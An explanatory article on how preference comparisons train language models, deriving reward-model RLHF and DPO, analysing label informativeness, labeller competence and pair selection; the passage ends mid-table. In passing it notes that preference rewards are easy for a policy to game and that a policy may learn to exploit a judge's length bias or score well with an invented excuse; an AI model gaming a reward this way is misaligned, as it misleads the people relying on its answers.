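# How the competence of the policy and the reward model determines what preference comparisons teach

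## What is a preference comparison, and whose competence affects it?

A preference comparison is a judgement that one of two answers to the same prompt is better than the other. Developers train language models on these judgements mainly because much of what people want from a model, such as tact or a sensible length, can't be checked automatically, while almost anyone can pick the better of two answers. Each judgement yields a preference pair: a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Developers mostly use these pairs in one of two ways. In reward-model RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), they first train a separate model to score answers and then train the language model to write answers that score well. In DPO (direct preference optimization), they train the language model on the pairs without a separate scoring model.

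Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces preference comparisons to 2017, when Christiano and colleagues had people compare clips of agents playing Atari games. OpenAI's InstructGPT established the standard method for language models in 2022, and DPO appeared in May 2023.

### From one pair to a reward model

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A student asks how to answer a professor's email about an overdue assignment. One reply recommends a polite apology, a reasonable explanation and a new submission date. The other tells the student to say they're busy and let the professor deal with it. A human labeller prefers the first reply.

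The model that will learn from this pair writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability it assigns to a whole reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of the reply's tokens. Researchers call the model, viewed as a probability distribution over replies, the policy.

By the time the policy meets any preference pairs it has normally gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect good answers and adjust the model to minimise $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ on them, which raises their probability. As Zeng and colleagues point out, this amounts to minimising the KL divergence from the demonstrator's distribution to the model's. The KL divergence

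$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right]$$

measures how far the distribution $q$ lies from $p$, and it is zero only when the two are identical. SFT, then, is imitation. It could make use of the polite reply and would have no use for the blunt one.

Learning from the contrast takes an assumption about how preferences relate to quality. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every answer a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and sets the chance that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

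$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the polite reply's reward is one unit above the blunt one's, labellers choose it 73 percent of the time; with a gap of three units, they choose it 95 percent of the time. The formula can be read as a description of a labeller who perceives each answer's reward with some random error and picks whichever looks larger. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the probability of choosing an answer is exactly the logistic function $\sigma$ of the reward gap.

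The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding a hundred to both leaves every predicted choice the same. Under this model, the label on the email pair is therefore evidence that the polite reply is better than the blunt one, but not that the polite reply is good.

Nobody can observe the hidden reward, so developers estimate it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the common practice: take the SFT model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and fit this reward model $r_\phi$ to the labelled pairs by minimising

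$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right],$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. Suppose the untrained reward model scores the polite reply at 0.3 and the blunt one at 0.8. It then gives the labeller's actual choice a probability of only 38 percent, and the loss on this pair is 0.97. Training moves the two scores until the polite reply leads; at a lead of two units the loss has dropped to 0.13.

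The second stage leaves the two replies behind. The policy writes fresh answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward minus a penalty:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

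Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

So in reward-model RLHF, the email pair influences the policy only through what the reward model learned from it. Suppose the policy drafts a third reply that is long, courteous, and built around an invented bereavement. Its score depends on whether the reward model learned to favor the polite reply's courtesy, length, honesty, or some mixture of these. One label is not enough to determine which, though the thousands of other pairs in the data may be.

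### From the same objective to DPO

The second stage has an exact solution in theory, and Rafailov and colleagues noticed that this solution makes the separate reward model unnecessary. Their derivation takes four steps, and Lambert works through the algebra line by line in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

**The optimal policy.** Fix any reward $r$ and a prompt $x$. Using the definition of the KL divergence, the objective becomes a single average over the policy's answers, $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y) - \beta \log \tfrac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\big]$. Now define

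$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Substituting this in turns the objective into $-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. It reweights the reference model by multiplying each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is why practitioners turned to reinforcement learning.

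**The reward in terms of the policy.** Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the term $\beta \log Z(x)$, which nobody could compute, appears in both rewards and cancels out of the difference.

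**The logistic loss.** What remains is a formula for the probability of the labeller's choice that contains only the optimal policy and the reference model. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, fit it to the labels exactly as one would fit a reward model, and the result is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

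Compare this with the reward-model loss and the two have the same shape. In the place of the reward stands

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

the implicit reward. An answer has a high implicit reward when training has made it more probable than it was in the reference model, whatever its probability was to begin with. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are the same, so every answer in the world has an implicit reward of zero. The polite reply and the blunt one tie, the predicted preference is 50 percent, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. That holds even for a policy which already writes polite replies nearly every time. From there each update pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down.

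In DPO, $\beta$ determines how much the policy's probabilities must change to produce a given difference in implicit reward. Suppose the labels support a reward gap of one unit between the polite reply and the blunt one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy has to multiply the reference model's odds of the polite reply over the blunt one by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, to match the labels. With $\beta = 0.25$, the factor is only $e^4$, about 55. A large $\beta$ thus keeps the policy close to the reference model, as it does in reinforcement learning.

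DPO and reward-model RLHF are not interchangeable. The first step of the derivation assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over replies, and the last step recovers the true reward only if the comparisons are rich enough to determine it. Real networks and datasets don't meet these conditions. DPO also trains on pairs of replies that have already been written, whereas reward-model RLHF trains on replies the policy generates during training.

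### Where competence enters

These formulas have no term for competence, but whoever writes the answers, whoever judges them, and the models being fitted each have their own level of competence.

Answers in a preference comparison are on-policy if the model in training (the policy) wrote them, and off-policy if another model or a person did. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outline, both answers are on-policy, because the reference model writes them and training starts from that model. Rafailov and colleagues expected that many users would prefer to reuse public datasets. When the SFT model behind a dataset is unavailable, they advised first training the reference model on the chosen answers, to narrow its mismatch with the unavailable model. Off-policy data has since become common. For its fixed set of pairs, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, used 24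 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 675 billion parameters, picked so that the answers would vary widely in quality. An off-policy pair can therefore consist of two answers far better than anything the policy could write, two far worse, or one of each.

Each pair then needs a label for which answer is better. In the original recipe, a person chose the label. In most of the popular datasets, according to Lambert, a strong language model now does this, and such judges are known to favour long answers and text that resembles their own. Other pairs are labelled by a rule, without a judge. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) built the pairs for the reasoning version of their open model by taking every chosen answer from Qwen 3 32B and every rejected answer from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B, presuming that the larger model's answer would be better. The data for the non-reasoning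 version combines both approaches. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists 125,000 pairs labelled by the same rule, 125,000 in which GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 models, and 10,000 from longer conversations. The ability of the writers has to be considered separately from the ability of the labeller, because a good judge can rank poor answers and good answers can be labelled carelessly.

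Reward-model RLHF adds another judge, the reward model. Ordering the email pair correctly is easier than its other task, scoring replies that neither the labeller nor the writers of the data ever produced. The policy learns from any errors in those scores. Some developers avoid this risk. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) restricts reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers a program can check, on the grounds that a reward model's noise could overwhelm the training signal. NVIDIA has instead made the reward model more capable. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) replaces the bare score of a Bradley–Terry reward model with a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its assessment, and cites several studies in which such models generalised better. The successor to that model, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), compares each of the policy's answers with one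 fixed answer from an outside model, Gemma 4 31B, so the outside model's ability matters even when the policy is training on its own answers.

Finally, the policy's own ability matters through the reference model. In the formula for $\pi^*$, a factor that depends on the reward multiplies the reference model's probability of each reply. Suppose the reference model is a thousand times more likely to write the blunt reply than the polite one, and the reward model correctly scores the polite reply one unit higher. With $\beta = 0.25$, the optimal policy improves the polite reply's odds by a factor of 55 but still writes the blunt reply about 18 times as often. With $\beta = 0.1$, it writes the polite reply about 22 times as often as the blunt one. A weak model can therefore stay weak even when the comparison is correct and the reward model has learned it perfectly. In DPO, the policy also serves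 as the reward model, so the network that has to write better emails must also work out from the pairs what makes an email better.

How competent the policy is when it trains on preference pairs depends on when developers introduce them, which varies. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes a recipe that it dates to the open models of 2024. The recipe starts with SFT, continues with DPO, and ends with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, for instance by comparing a sum with the known result or running code against tests. Ettinger and colleagues kept this order in December 2025, but observed that most builders of reasoning models had dropped the preference stage. Some other projects still include it. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) puts DPO directly after SFT, with a separate set of pairs for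 each of two model sizes, and *Thomson* (2026) uses off-policy DPO to accustom its model to research tools before reinforcement learning begins.

Other teams train on preferences at the end. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) runs RLHF after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and on software engineering. Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon (*Rufus-Air*, 2026) made RLHF the last of eight stages because a preference score on open-ended requests is the easiest reward to game, and they wanted the policy to spend as little time as possible optimising it. The stage raised their model's win rate on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark from 38.6 to 53.0 percent. *Apertus 1.5* also applies DPO after reinforcement learning, first on the fixed pairs and then with online DPO. This variant draws new answers from the model as it trains.

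The largest recent pipelines, such as those in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), train specialist models for separate domains. A single student then writes its own answers and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on them. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, one of the specialists is an "alignment teacher" trained mainly by RLHF, so the final model learns preferences indirectly, through that teacher.

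The same email pair may therefore be used to train a model fresh from SFT or one with months of further training, and it would probably not teach both the same thing. A policy that already writes better emails than the polite reply would not improve by copying it, though the contrast with the blunt reply could still move the policy in a useful direction. Ettinger and colleagues report such a case, in which imitating a strong model's answers hurt but learning to prefer them to worse ones helped. A policy that writes far worse emails than both replies might be unable to learn from either. And if the labeller rewarded length, or the reward model scored length as courtesy, a capable policy may learn the mistake faster. The loss functions alone don't determine what a pair teaches, because its writers, its judge and the model in training can each be weak or strong.

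## When does a comparison carry information?

Suppose a developer can collect one more label and has two candidate pairs. One compares the polite reply to the professor with the blunt one, and the other compares the polite reply with a copy in which a comma has moved. The first pair is plainly more informative, but researchers use that word for several different quantities: how much the label narrows down the hidden reward, how much it changes the model trained on it, and how much it improves the final policy. A label can be high on one of these measures and low on another. For example, a labeller's mistake may cause a large update but reveal nothing true, while a correct label may only give information about the reward for answers that the policy never writes.

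### What a label reveals about the reward

Let $D$ be the difference between two answers' rewards, so that a labeller picks the first answer with probability $p = \sigma(D)$. Fisher information, the standard statistical measure of how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity, is the average squared slope of the observation's log-probability. Here the slope is $1-p$ if the labeller picks the first answer and $-p$ if the labeller picks the second, which gives

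$$I(D) = p\,(1-p)^2 + (1-p)\,p^2 = p\,(1-p).$$

The information is 0.25 at $D=0$, 0.105 at $D=2$ and 0.018 at $D=4$. Its reciprocal is roughly the variance of an estimate based on one label. A developer therefore needs about 16 labels to estimate $D$ with a standard error of half a unit when the answers tie, 38 when the gap is two units and 226 when it is four. At a gap of four, labellers choose the better answer 98 percent of the time, and only the rare exceptions help distinguish a gap of four from a gap of six. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare such a pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

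The same slope governs the size of the update. When a reward model trains on a label, the gradient on the gap between its two scores has a magnitude of one minus the probability it gave to that label. If the model already puts the gap at four, the magnitude is 0.018 for a label that agrees and 0.982 for one that contradicts it. As long as the reward model is right about the gap, the average squared gradient is $p(1-p)$, so squared update size matches information on average. The two can differ on a single label, because an accidental mislabel can produce as large an update as a real correction.

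Fisher information measures how precisely labels estimate the size of the gap. If a developer only wants to know which answer is better, near-ties need many more labels. Getting the estimate two standard errors away from zero takes about 20 labels when the gap is one unit and about 1,600 when it is a tenth of a unit, even though each label on the near-tie carries slightly more information. Zhao and Jun (2026) therefore argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that labels should go to pairs whose order is still in doubt. In their example, one of $d$ unrelated pairs has a small gap $\varepsilon$ and the rest have a gap of one. A rule that always labels the pair with the widest error margin needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels, while a rule that drops each pair once its order is clear needs on the order of $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\varepsilon =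 0.1$, that is 10,000 against 200, leaving out constants and logarithms. Whether the near-tie is worth so many labels depends on the purpose, because getting the order of two almost equally good answers wrong makes a policy almost no worse.

### Why near-duplicates teach nothing

Developers label pairs in order to score other answers, so what matters is what a label reveals about the reward model's parameters. In the simplest case the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y)$. For a language model, $\phi$ can be the list of a few thousand numbers that its last layer computes for an answer. Write $z = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$ for the feature difference. Then $D = \theta^\top z$, and the label's information about the weights is the matrix

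$$I(\theta) = p\,(1-p)\; z z^\top.$$

Suppose there are only two features, courtesy and length, and the polite reply exceeds the blunt one by three units of courtesy and one of length. Then

$$z z^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 3 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose determinant is zero. Any number of labels on this pair measures only the combination $3\theta_{\text{courtesy}} + \theta_{\text{length}}$, and leaves open whether the labellers like courtesy or length. A second pair, of two equally courteous replies that differ by two units of length, adds 4 to the bottom-right entry and raises the determinant to 36 (leaving aside the $p(1-p)$ factors). D-optimal design, a method from classical statistics, picks the set of pairs that makes this determinant largest, which shrinks the volume of the region where the true weights plausibly lie.

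For the two replies that differ by a comma, $z$ is almost zero. The labeller chooses almost at random, so $p(1-p)$ is near its maximum of 0.25, but the label carries almost no information because information grows with the square of the feature difference. A larger $z$ usually means a larger $D$, which makes the label more predictable and lowers $p(1-p)$. With a single feature of weight one, the information $z^2 p(1-p)$ is 0.0025 at $z = 0.1$ and 0.20 at $z = 1$. It peaks at 0.44 near $z = 2.4$ and falls to 0.28 at $z = 4$. The most informative pairs are therefore clearly different, but close enough in reward that labellers still pick the worse answer about one time in twelve.

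Large reward models are not linear, so researchers often train several and look for pairs on which they disagree. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes a standard criterion for this, the mutual information between the label and the reward model's parameters. This is the current uncertainty about the label minus the average uncertainty that would remain if we knew the true parameters. Suppose two equally plausible reward models give the first answer a 90 percent and a 10 percent chance of winning. Their average is 50 percent, and the label provides 0.53 bits of information about which model is right. If both models give 50 percent, the average is the same but the label provides no information.

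*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) measures disagreement by the variance of the predicted preference across 100 small networks on top of one language model. One prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. Among the available response pairs, the variance was lowest for "Positive." against "Positive sentiment." and highest for "positive" against "Neutral."

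### How the labeller's competence changes the information

A common way to model competence is to multiply the reward difference $D$ by a factor $c$, so that the labeller picks the first answer with probability $p = \sigma(cD)$. Doubling the random error in the labeller's perception of each reward halves $c$. The information about $D$ becomes $c^2 p(1-p)$. Greater competence raises the factor $c^2$ because each choice is more sensitive to $D$, but it lowers $p(1-p)$ when $D \neq 0$ because the choice is more predictable.

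| Labeller | $D=0$ | $D=2$ | $D=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless ($c=0.5$) | 0.063 | 0.049 | 0.026 |
| Average ($c=1$) | 0.250 | 0.105 | 0.018 |
| Careful ($c=2$) | 1.000 | 0.071 | 0.001 |

On a near-tie, the careful labeller's choice carries 16 times as much information as the careless one's, but at a gap of four it carries about a twentieth as much. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) explains why. A perfect labeller always prefers the better answer, so the learner finds out which answer is better but not by how much. When a labeller sometimes mixes up answers of similar value, the frequency of the mistakes shows how close the answers are. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) proves more generally that the most reliable labeller is not always the most informative.

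The size of the gap matters to RLHF because it determines how strongly the optimal policy favours the better answer. But the result is narrow, because the careful labeller is always preferable if the only question is which answer is better. When the gap is known to be two units and only its direction is in doubt, a single label provides 0.16 bits of information if it comes from the careless labeller, 0.47 from the average one and 0.87 from the careful one.

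The benefit of mistakes also depends on labellers making them more often when the answers are close. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes another model, in which the labeller follows Bradley–Terry 90 percent of the time and otherwise answers at random. Under that model, an average labeller's information falls from 0.25 to 0.20 at $D=0$, from 0.105 to 0.067 at $D=2$, and from 0.018 to 0.004 at $D=4$. The proportional loss is greatest on lopsided pairs, because the rare choices of the worse answer, which would have helped measure the gap, now come mostly from random answers.

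A developer cannot determine $c$ from the labels alone, because they determine only the product $cD$. Careless labelling of small gaps can therefore look the same as careful labelling of even smaller ones. The survey points out that estimating $c$ requires already knowing some of the rewards. If every labeller has $c = 0.5$ and the developer assumes $c = 1$, the learned rewards will be half their true size. Training on them then has the same optimum as training on the true rewards with the KL penalty doubled, so the policy changes less than it should.

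Competence also varies from pair to pair. Liu and colleagues give each labeller a separate factor for each topic. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) lets the factor depend on the individual question and considers the case where it is zero. Someone who can't follow either of two proofs will still pick one if asked. Their labels may look like ordinary noisy data, but they carry no information about which proof is better or by how much.

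Weak labellers may still be more useful for comparing responses than for writing them. In a simulated environment, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that demonstrations were the most informative kind of feedback when the human was highly rational, but that comparisons became more informative than demonstrations as the human became less rational.

### How often a policy produces a useful pair

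The competence of the writers decides which pairs are available to label. Take a question with a right answer, and a policy that gets it right with probability $s$. If the policy answers twice, one answer is right and the other wrong with probability

$$s(1-s) + (1-s)s = 2s(1-s).$$

The chance that a pair contains one right and one wrong answer is 50 percent at $s = 0.5$, 18 percent at $s = 0.1$, and only about 2 percent at $s = 0.01$ or $s = 0.99$. Nearly all pairs contain two wrong answers at $s = 0.01$ and two right answers at $s = 0.99$, so in either case about 98 percent of the labels carry no information about correctness. A labeller who must choose anyway will use something else, such as tone or length, and the reward model will learn that instead.

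Policies with the same average accuracy can differ widely in how often they produce a pair with one correct and one incorrect answer. If a policy has a 50 percent chance of answering each question correctly, half of its pairs contain this contrast. If it instead solves half the questions 99 percent of the time and the other half 1 percent of the time, its average accuracy is still 50 percent, but only about 2 percent of its pairs contain the contrast.

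Sampling more answers makes a contrast more likely. At $s=0.01$, the chance of having at least one right and one wrong answer rises to 15 percent with 16 answers and 47 percent with 64. Pairing the policy's answer with one from a stronger model helps more. If the policy is right 1 percent of the time and the other model 90 percent, 89 percent of the pairs contain a contrast, though this doesn't show that such a weak policy can use it.

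With graded judgements, a judge can distinguish between answers that a right-or-wrong check would score the same. A policy that never finishes a proof could learn from an examiner who gives one failed proof two marks out of ten and another four. Among correct proofs, the examiner can reward the clearer one. If the marks of a policy's answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\tau$, two of its answers differ by $1.13\,\tau$ on average, whatever the mean. The usefulness of a comparison then depends on how much the policy's answers vary in quality rather than on how good they are. The spread of a reward model's scores (the reward variance) matters for similar reasons in reinforcement learning. Comparisons still teach nothing if the policy fails in the same way every time. Grading is also harder for the judge, who has to tell which of two wrong proofs is closer to working, or which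 of two excellent answers is better.

### Does choosing the pairs pay off?

If some pairs carry far more information than others, choosing which pairs to label should reduce the number of labels needed. Shen and colleagues tested this with answers from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In each round they drew 500 prompts, used a selection rule to pick 125 to 1,000 pairs, labelled them with an existing reward model in place of a human, and retrained a small reward model. They compared eight rules by how well the resulting reward model ranked 500 new answers per prompt and how good its top choice was. D-optimal selection did best and varied least over five repetitions. Rules that used only half of the Fisher formula, such as choosing the pairs nearest to 50 percent or those with the most diverse features, did worse.

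Zhao and Jun compared their rule with random choice and four other methods, training a linear reward model on frozen features from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, 50 labels at a time. Averaged over 50 runs, their rule predicted held-out human preferences best. D-optimal selection started well but then stalled because their version didn't use the labels it had already collected. Choosing the pairs with predicted preferences nearest to 50 percent started slowly and caught up. They also built an artificial problem in which 40 of 100 pairs were near-ties that all differed in almost the same features. On this problem, choosing the most uncertain pairs performed far worse than every other method because it used its labels on one direction in feature space and not on the others.

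Results are more mixed on human data that records who made each judgement. Liu and colleagues used 42,306 comparisons from one such dataset, PRISM. They sorted the labellers into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, estimated a reliability factor for each combination, and trained reward models on 5,000 labels chosen in batches of 50. The accuracy columns below show the share of benchmark pairs that the reward model ordered correctly. The last column shows the average human rating of the answers it picked from the two to four available for each PRISM question.

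| What the method selected | AlpacaEval, easy | AlpacaEval, hard | Python code | Rating of picked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs and labellers | 90.6% | 90.6% | 58.0% | 69.7 |
| Pairs only | 81.9% | 83.4% | 56.8% | 68.4 |
| Labellers only | 83.1% | 86.8% | 52.8% | 69.3 |
| Neither (random) | 79.0% | 85.0% | 53.4% | 68.7 |

Selecting both the pairs and the labellers beat random selection in every column, but selecting only the pairs did worse than random on the hard AlpacaEval questions and on the ratings. An earlier method that also selects only pairs picked answers with an average rating of 66.2. A selection rule can only be as good as its model of the reward and the labellers, and real preferences may not be linear in a language model's features. Selecting both gained one rating point in use, which is less than it gained on the benchmarks, and estimating the reliability factors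 requires its own preference data.

The largest reported reduction in labels comes from Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Their 9-billion-parameter policy generated 16 answers to each prompt, and the labeller compared the two on which the ensemble disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the policy matched one trained by conventional RLHF on 200,000. Part of this tenfold reduction came from updating the policy and reward model continually as labels arrived. A fairer control kept the continual updates but picked two of the 16 answers at random; it also beat conventional RLHF, though by less. The simulated labeller was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro whose choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so the experiment leaves out the inattention and uneven expertise of real people. The team's figure of a thousandfold reduction at a million labels is an extrapolation.

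### From a better reward estimate to a better policy

D-optimal selection treats all the reward model's weights as equally worth knowing, but a policy may depend heavily on some and hardly at all on others. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, start from the final policy instead. They study DPO and ask how far the trained policy $\hat\pi_n$ falls short of the best policy $\pi^*$ on the KL-penalised objective $J$ after $n$ labels. Under assumptions that include a policy class able to represent $\pi^*$, they show that for large enough $n$, with high probability,

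$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi_n) \;\le\; \frac{C}{n}\, \mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma^{\dagger}\big).$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ measures how strongly the selected pairs differ along each direction of the parameters, and $\Sigma^\dagger$ is its generalised inverse. The matrix $I$ measures how much the policy's answer probabilities change as the parameters move in each direction. Han and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no other method using the same labels can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

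A small example shows how the policy-based criterion differs from D-optimal design. Suppose there are two directions and the policy is a hundred times more sensitive to the first ($I$ has entries 10 and 0.1). A share $w$ of the labels goes to pairs that reveal the first direction, and the rest go to pairs that reveal the second. D-optimal design maximises $w(1-w)$, so it splits the labels evenly, and the trace is $10/0.5 + 0.1/0.5 = 20.2$. The policy-based criterion minimises the trace itself, $10/w + 0.1/(1-w)$, which gives the first direction 91 percent of the labels and lowers the trace to 12.1.

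The ideal selection depends on the best policy, which nobody knows in advance, so Han and colleagues use the reference model instead. They prove that this substitution does little harm if the reference model is close enough to the best policy. In a simulation with 200 prompts and 16 candidate answers each, the gap to the best policy was 4 to 44 percent smaller with their selection than with a rival design aimed at learning rankings. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on half of Anthropic's 160,800 preference pairs. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, training on the half they selected gave higher win rates than training on an arbitrary half.

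The simulations also included a rule that samples both answers from the reference policy, much as a developer does when collecting two answers per prompt for labelling. This rule performed poorly, and in the simplest simulation it barely improved with more labels. The simulated reference policies put most of their probability on a few answers, so the rule kept comparing those few.

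## How does one DPO update pull towards one answer and push away from the other?

DPO lowers its loss by gradient descent. At each step it works out how the loss on a few pairs would change with each of the network's parameters, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. For a single pair the loss is $-\log\sigma(u)$, where

$$u = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$$

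is the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one in implicit reward. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$. The reference model is frozen, so the gradient of an implicit reward is just $\beta$ times the gradient of the policy's log-probability. The update therefore follows the direction

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \beta\; \underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\; \Big[\underbrace{\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}_{\text{pull}} \;-\; \underbrace{\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}_{\text{push}}\Big].$$

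A DPO update adds two gradients, both multiplied by the same weight. The first is the gradient of SFT on the chosen answer, which pulls the policy towards that answer and produces the imitation effect. The second is the gradient of SFT on the rejected answer with its sign reversed, which pushes the policy away from that answer and produces the avoidance effect.

### What the weight depends on

Every implicit reward starts at zero, so at the first DPO update the weight is $\sigma(0) = 1/2$ for every pair, no matter how good the policy already is at writing emails. By contrast, a reward model that already scores courtesy highly barely changes after training on another pair in which the courteous answer wins.

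Rafailov and colleagues describe the weight as larger when the implicit reward ranks the two answers in the wrong order. But the implicit reward measures change since the start of training, so it can rank the answers differently from the policy's own probabilities. Suppose the reference model is 10,000 times as likely to write the blunt reply as the preferred, polite one, and training has cut that to 1,000 times. The implicit reward is now higher for the polite reply, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the weight has dropped to 0.44, though the policy still almost always writes the blunt one. A policy that started out 1,000 times as likely to write the polite reply and is now only 100 times as likely has a weight of 0.56, though it still almost always writes the polite one.

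With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight falls to 0.27 once the policy has multiplied the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by 22,000. If both answers are 200 tokens long, this only requires the difference between their log-probabilities to change by an average of about 0.05 per token. The weight thus shrinks as the policy learns a pair, which matters because the language model could degenerate when Rafailov and colleagues left the weight out.

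Changing the reference model changes the starting weights. *Pre-DPO* (2025) describes a method that first trains a policy on the pairs in the ordinary way, then restarts from the original policy and trains it with the first run's result as the reference model. If the first run multiplied the chosen answer's odds by 22,000, the second run starts with a weight of 0.73 on that pair. If the first run left the odds unchanged or lowered them, as it might with a wrong label, the weight starts at 0.5 or below.

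In ordinary DPO, the policy's ability affects the first update only through the pull and the push. A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits $s_i$ into probabilities $p_i = e^{s_i} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) points out that the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits has a total size of $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. A token the policy gave a 99 percent chance contributes 0.02, and one it gave a 1 percent chance contributes 1.98. Answers full of tokens the policy would rarely write therefore produce larger gradients than answers in its own style, even though the weight is the same.

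### An update with three possible answers

Suppose a policy can give only three answers to a prompt, A, B and C, and training can change each answer's logit independently. A gradient step that raises one answer's log-probability raises that answer's logit, but also lowers all three logits, each in proportion to its own answer's probability. The pull towards the chosen answer therefore changes the logits by $h(e_w - p)$, and the push away from the rejected answer changes them by $h(p - e_l)$. Here $p$ is the list of the three probabilities, $e_w$ and $e_l$ are lists with a one for the chosen or rejected answer and zeros elsewhere, and the step size $h$ is the learning rate times $\beta$ times the weight. Adding the two changes cancels $p$, so the chosen answer's logit rises by $h$, the rejected answer's falls by $h$, and the third answer's stays the same.

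The third answer's probability changes anyway, because the three must still add up to one. For a small step,

$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta p_w &= +h\, p_w\,(1 - p_w + p_l),\\
\Delta p_l &= -h\, p_l\,(1 + p_w - p_l),\\
\Delta p_k &= -h\, p_k\,(p_w - p_l) \quad \text{for any other answer } k.
\end{aligned}$$

*Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) derives the same update for a large network by assuming that the parameter changes that move one answer's logit do not change the others.

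Suppose the policy gives A a probability of 0.6, B 0.3 and C 0.1, and a labeller prefers C to B. With $h = 0.1$, the update has the following effects.

| | A (not in the pair) | B (rejected) | C (chosen) |
|---|---|---|---|
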